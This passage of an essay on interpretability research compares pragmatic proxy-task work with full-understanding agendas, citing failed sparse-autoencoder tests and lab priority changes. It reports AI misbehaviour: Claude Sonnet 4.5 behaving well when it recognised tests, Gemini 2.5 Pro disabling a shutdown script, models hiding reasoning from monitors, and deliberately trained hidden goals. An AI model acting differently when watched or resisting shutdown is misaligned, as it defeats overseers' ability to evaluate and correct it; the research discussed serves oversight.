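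Smith and colleagues gave basic research on SAEs lower priority "for the moment". They kept using SAEs as a tool and thought others should still work on them, but suspected that the field had invested too much in them. The experiment alone would not have persuaded them to change direction, but other researchers had also reported poor results when they used SAEs to make a model forget information or to steer its behaviour.

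### Which claim failed

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, thought the team had tested the wrong thing, because even a perfect SAE might not help a classifier cope with unfamiliar prompts. On this view, the experiment tested whether classifiers work better when they rely on a few understandable concepts, and its failure counted against interpretability in general at least as much as against SAEs. Smith and colleagues admitted that they were no longer sure an ideal SAE would have won. Perhaps harmful intent doesn't reduce to a few simple concepts, or perhaps it does and their SAEs had missed some of them. The failed experiment alone couldn't show which explanation was right, which is the problem Duhem described.

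Nanda, by then at Google DeepMind, replied that several failures together had changed his mind. He thought that if SAEs were as good as people had hoped, it shouldn't be so hard to find uses for them. Suppose a practical test has a 60% chance of failing if SAEs are a major advance, because some tasks don't suit them, and a 90% chance if they aren't. Someone who starts out 50% confident that SAEs are a major advance should drop to 40% after one failure and to about 12% after five. The real tests are less independent than this calculation assumes. For example, Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both the Google DeepMind study and Kantamneni and colleagues' paper.

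In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, though, those researchers describe wanting SAEs to win and repeatedly finding promising results that disappeared once they had looked hard for a strong method to compare SAEs with. A field that published the promising results and skipped the comparison would look much more successful than it is.

So the tests refuted the fairly narrow claim that the SAEs of the time would give better detectors of harmful intent on unfamiliar prompts. They also made it seem less likely that SAEs could provide a complete and tidy list of a model's concepts. Marks agreed that people who had hoped to make AI safe by inspecting such a list should reconsider.

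The claim that SAEs help researchers notice things they weren't looking for held up. Researchers had used SAEs to discover that models represent whether they know facts about a person or place. In another experiment, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model, and others who hadn't been told the goal used SAEs to help find it. But Marks, who worked on that experiment, later noted that an ordinary search of the training data by meaning also worked well.

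### Nanda's case for proxy tasks

In a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Nanda said that the most ambitious version of interpretability was probably dead. He now saw a good chance of moderate benefits instead of a small chance of enormous ones. He said publicly which hope he had given up, rather than quietly moving to the next route to impact on a list.

That December, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) urged other researchers to change direction as well. They want each project to have a goal that matters for safety and a proxy task, measurable on today's models, to track progress toward that goal. A proxy task is good if success on it would make researchers more confident of reaching the goal. They think they wasted much of 2024 improving how well SAEs rebuilt a model's activity, because nobody knew what a better score would make possible.

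Their main example concerns Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic was checking before its release in 2025. In some of Anthropic's tests, the model's rate of bad behaviour had fallen to 0%. It had become good at recognising tests, and behaved well when it did. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a pattern of internal activity associated with this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. They had found the pattern by comparing the model's activity on just two contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better than this method.

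Another possible explanation for the increase to 8% is that the pattern included something besides awareness of tests, and subtracting it caused bad behaviour that the model would never have shown otherwise. Nanda and colleagues doubt this but accept that researchers have to check for it. A good control would be to subtract other patterns of the same size and see whether the model also behaves worse.

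They also recommend starting with the method that takes the least effort. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that was meant to shut it down, the team read the model's written reasoning and saw confusion about whether to finish the task or allow the shutdown. They changed the prompt to say that shutdown came first, and the model then always complied, so they didn't need to examine its internals.

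Nanda and colleagues say that researchers who prefer to explore may do so for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and should then look for a task that confirms what they have found. Choosing the task afterwards weakens the evidence, because researchers can keep trying tasks until one confirms their finding, just as an aid team can keep switching measures until one improves. Researchers could fix this by asking somebody else to choose a second task before they see any results from it.

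### Gao's case for full understanding

Four days later, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) defended the goal that Nanda's team had abandoned. Leo Gao works on interpretability at OpenAI but was giving a personal opinion. He argues that people who don't know why a safety method works can't tell when it will stop working. Future AI systems may be very different from today's, so a trick that passes every current test could fail without warning. Gao compares relying on such tricks to fixing broken software by changing settings at random until the problem goes away.

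Gao asks for patience backed by evidence, and he accepts two kinds of feedback that don't require a practical use. In the first, researchers write an explanation of what a feature responds to, use it to predict the feature's activity, and replace the real values in the model with the predicted ones. If the explanation is right, the model should work as well as before. In the second, they identify the circuit (the set of connected parts) that they think produces some behaviour and disable everything else. If they have found the whole circuit, the behaviour should continue.

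These tests are easy to fail. Gao says every existing method scores zero on the strictest versions devised so far, so researchers use weaker ones. He still sees progress. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen components, each with 64 channels, or over 1,500 channels in all. Gao's team has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But it trained new models designed to be easy to read, while the earlier researchers studied an existing one. Gao thinks his team could extend its methods to existing models, but this is still a prediction.

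He hopes the field can produce a fully readable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018, and learn from it how to do the same for larger models. He gives no date. A funder could ask him for one, and for the score at which a model would count as readable.

| | Nanda and colleagues | Gao |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback they accept | Success at a task that matters for safety, compared with simpler methods | Explanations and circuits that can stand in for the real parts without making the model worse |
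| Best objection to the other side | A better score may not let anyone do anything new | A method that nobody understands may fail on the next kind of AI |
| What would count against their approach | Methods that pass today's tasks keep failing on later models | Scores stop improving, or improve only on small, specially built models |

A commenter replied to Gao that full understanding is impossible because a model contains far more detail than a person can hold in mind. The commenter added that even an answer to one question could be wrong because of hidden structure elsewhere in the model. If Gao would accept a rough understanding that is only more reliable than the alternatives, the commenter didn't see what made the approach ambitious. Gao admits that full understanding may not be possible, but thinks it would be valuable enough to justify trying.

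### What proxy tasks miss

Nanda and colleagues warn that the main danger of their approach is that researchers may get better at the proxy without getting closer to the goal. Their example is a lie detector that catches a model only when the model writes something like "I should lie now". If 95 of the 100 lies in a test include such an admission, the detector will score 95%, but it might catch almost none of the lies told by a model that had learned not to write its plans down. They recommend that researchers keep asking how success on the proxy could fail to reflect progress toward the goal, and change the task when that happens.

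This may not be enough if careers depend on results. An aid worker paid a bonus for each nurse trained has less reason to find out why earlier courses failed, and researchers in a field that rewards scores could likewise have less reason to seek understanding. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* similarly argues that work will survive for beating simpler methods rather than for explaining the model.

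Another AI researcher, commenting on the pragmatic proposal, objected that the most important discoveries can't have a theory of change in advance. The researcher argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had thought of them. This is a complexity framing, and it is probably true of Newton and Darwin. But both were chosen because they succeeded, and the same argument could defend any scientist whose work led nowhere. The objection also applies only to claims about impact. Newton couldn't foresee satellites, but astronomers could check his predictions about the planets. Gao's tests can likewise show that an explanation of a model is wrong, even if nobody knows what a correct one would be used for.

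Nanda and colleagues concede that undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs, and they want part of the field to continue it. But they think too many researchers prefer it because it is more enjoyable. Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic did the work on Sonnet 4.5, told them he found practical tasks useful for confirming a result but not for guiding the search. One of his projects began with only a vague question about what a model's "assistant" character is, and had no clear goal for a month or two. It eventually led to a pattern that researchers could test as a way to make models harder to trick. A two-week limit might have ended that project, although the rule allows one extension.

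### The laboratories move in different directions

Lindsey (December 2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term plan to understand neural networks fully. Over the previous year, the team had turned to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside some basic science. It now investigates why models have misbehaved in real incidents and looks for signs of bad intentions that a model doesn't express in words.

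Two large laboratories had therefore put practical uses ahead of full understanding within about two years. Lindsey's reasons mostly concern new needs, so the decision isn't strong evidence that the old plan had failed. One reason is that newer models do more reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

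This also weakens one of the lessons of 2025. Reading Gemini's written reasoning was enough to explain why it resisted shutdown, but researchers may learn less this way from a model that writes out less of its reasoning. They will therefore need to repeat comparisons between interpretability and simpler methods as new models appear. The results could favour interpretability even if its tools stay the same.

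Meanwhile, the ambitious goal has found new supporters. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published in October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that researchers gave up on reading neurons directly because they had misread the early evidence. He blames the confusing neurons in one much-studied image model on its design and on weak tools. Almost none of the neurons in that model's last layer had seemed readable, but he reports that with later improvements to the design, and no change in size or training data, 99–100% of them are easy to interpret. He thinks researchers can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters.

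If Cammarata is right, SAEs were meant to solve a problem that networks mostly don't have, and their failure is weak evidence about whether full understanding is possible. That would defend the ambitious agenda against its worst results. By Lakatos's standard the defense is promising, because it makes new predictions about neurons that other people can check.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, began checking them on language models. They report that neurons are sparse, can be described concisely, and behave predictably. They tested their descriptions in several ways, including by simulating neurons' activity, and compared neurons with random directions in the model's activity. This comparison matters because interpretability methods can produce convincing explanations even for untrained networks. But Tigges and Cammarata are colleagues at Goodfire,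 so a replication by researchers elsewhere would be stronger evidence. Predicting when a neuron will be active is also closer to Gao's kind of test than to Nanda's.

According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, OpenAI has nonetheless discussed buying Goodfire or working with it, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's research. A large laboratory may therefore be willing to pay for ambitious interpretability research, but its interest doesn't make the research correct.

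The hidden-goal experiment suggests a test that both sides could accept, which MIRI's theorems never had. An outside group could train a different secret goal into each of twenty large models, then give one team descriptions of the neurons and let another team only talk to the models. Neither team should see the training data, since they could search it for the goals. If the first team found many more of the goals than the second, that would be evidence for Gao that the descriptions were accurate and for Nanda that they were useful.
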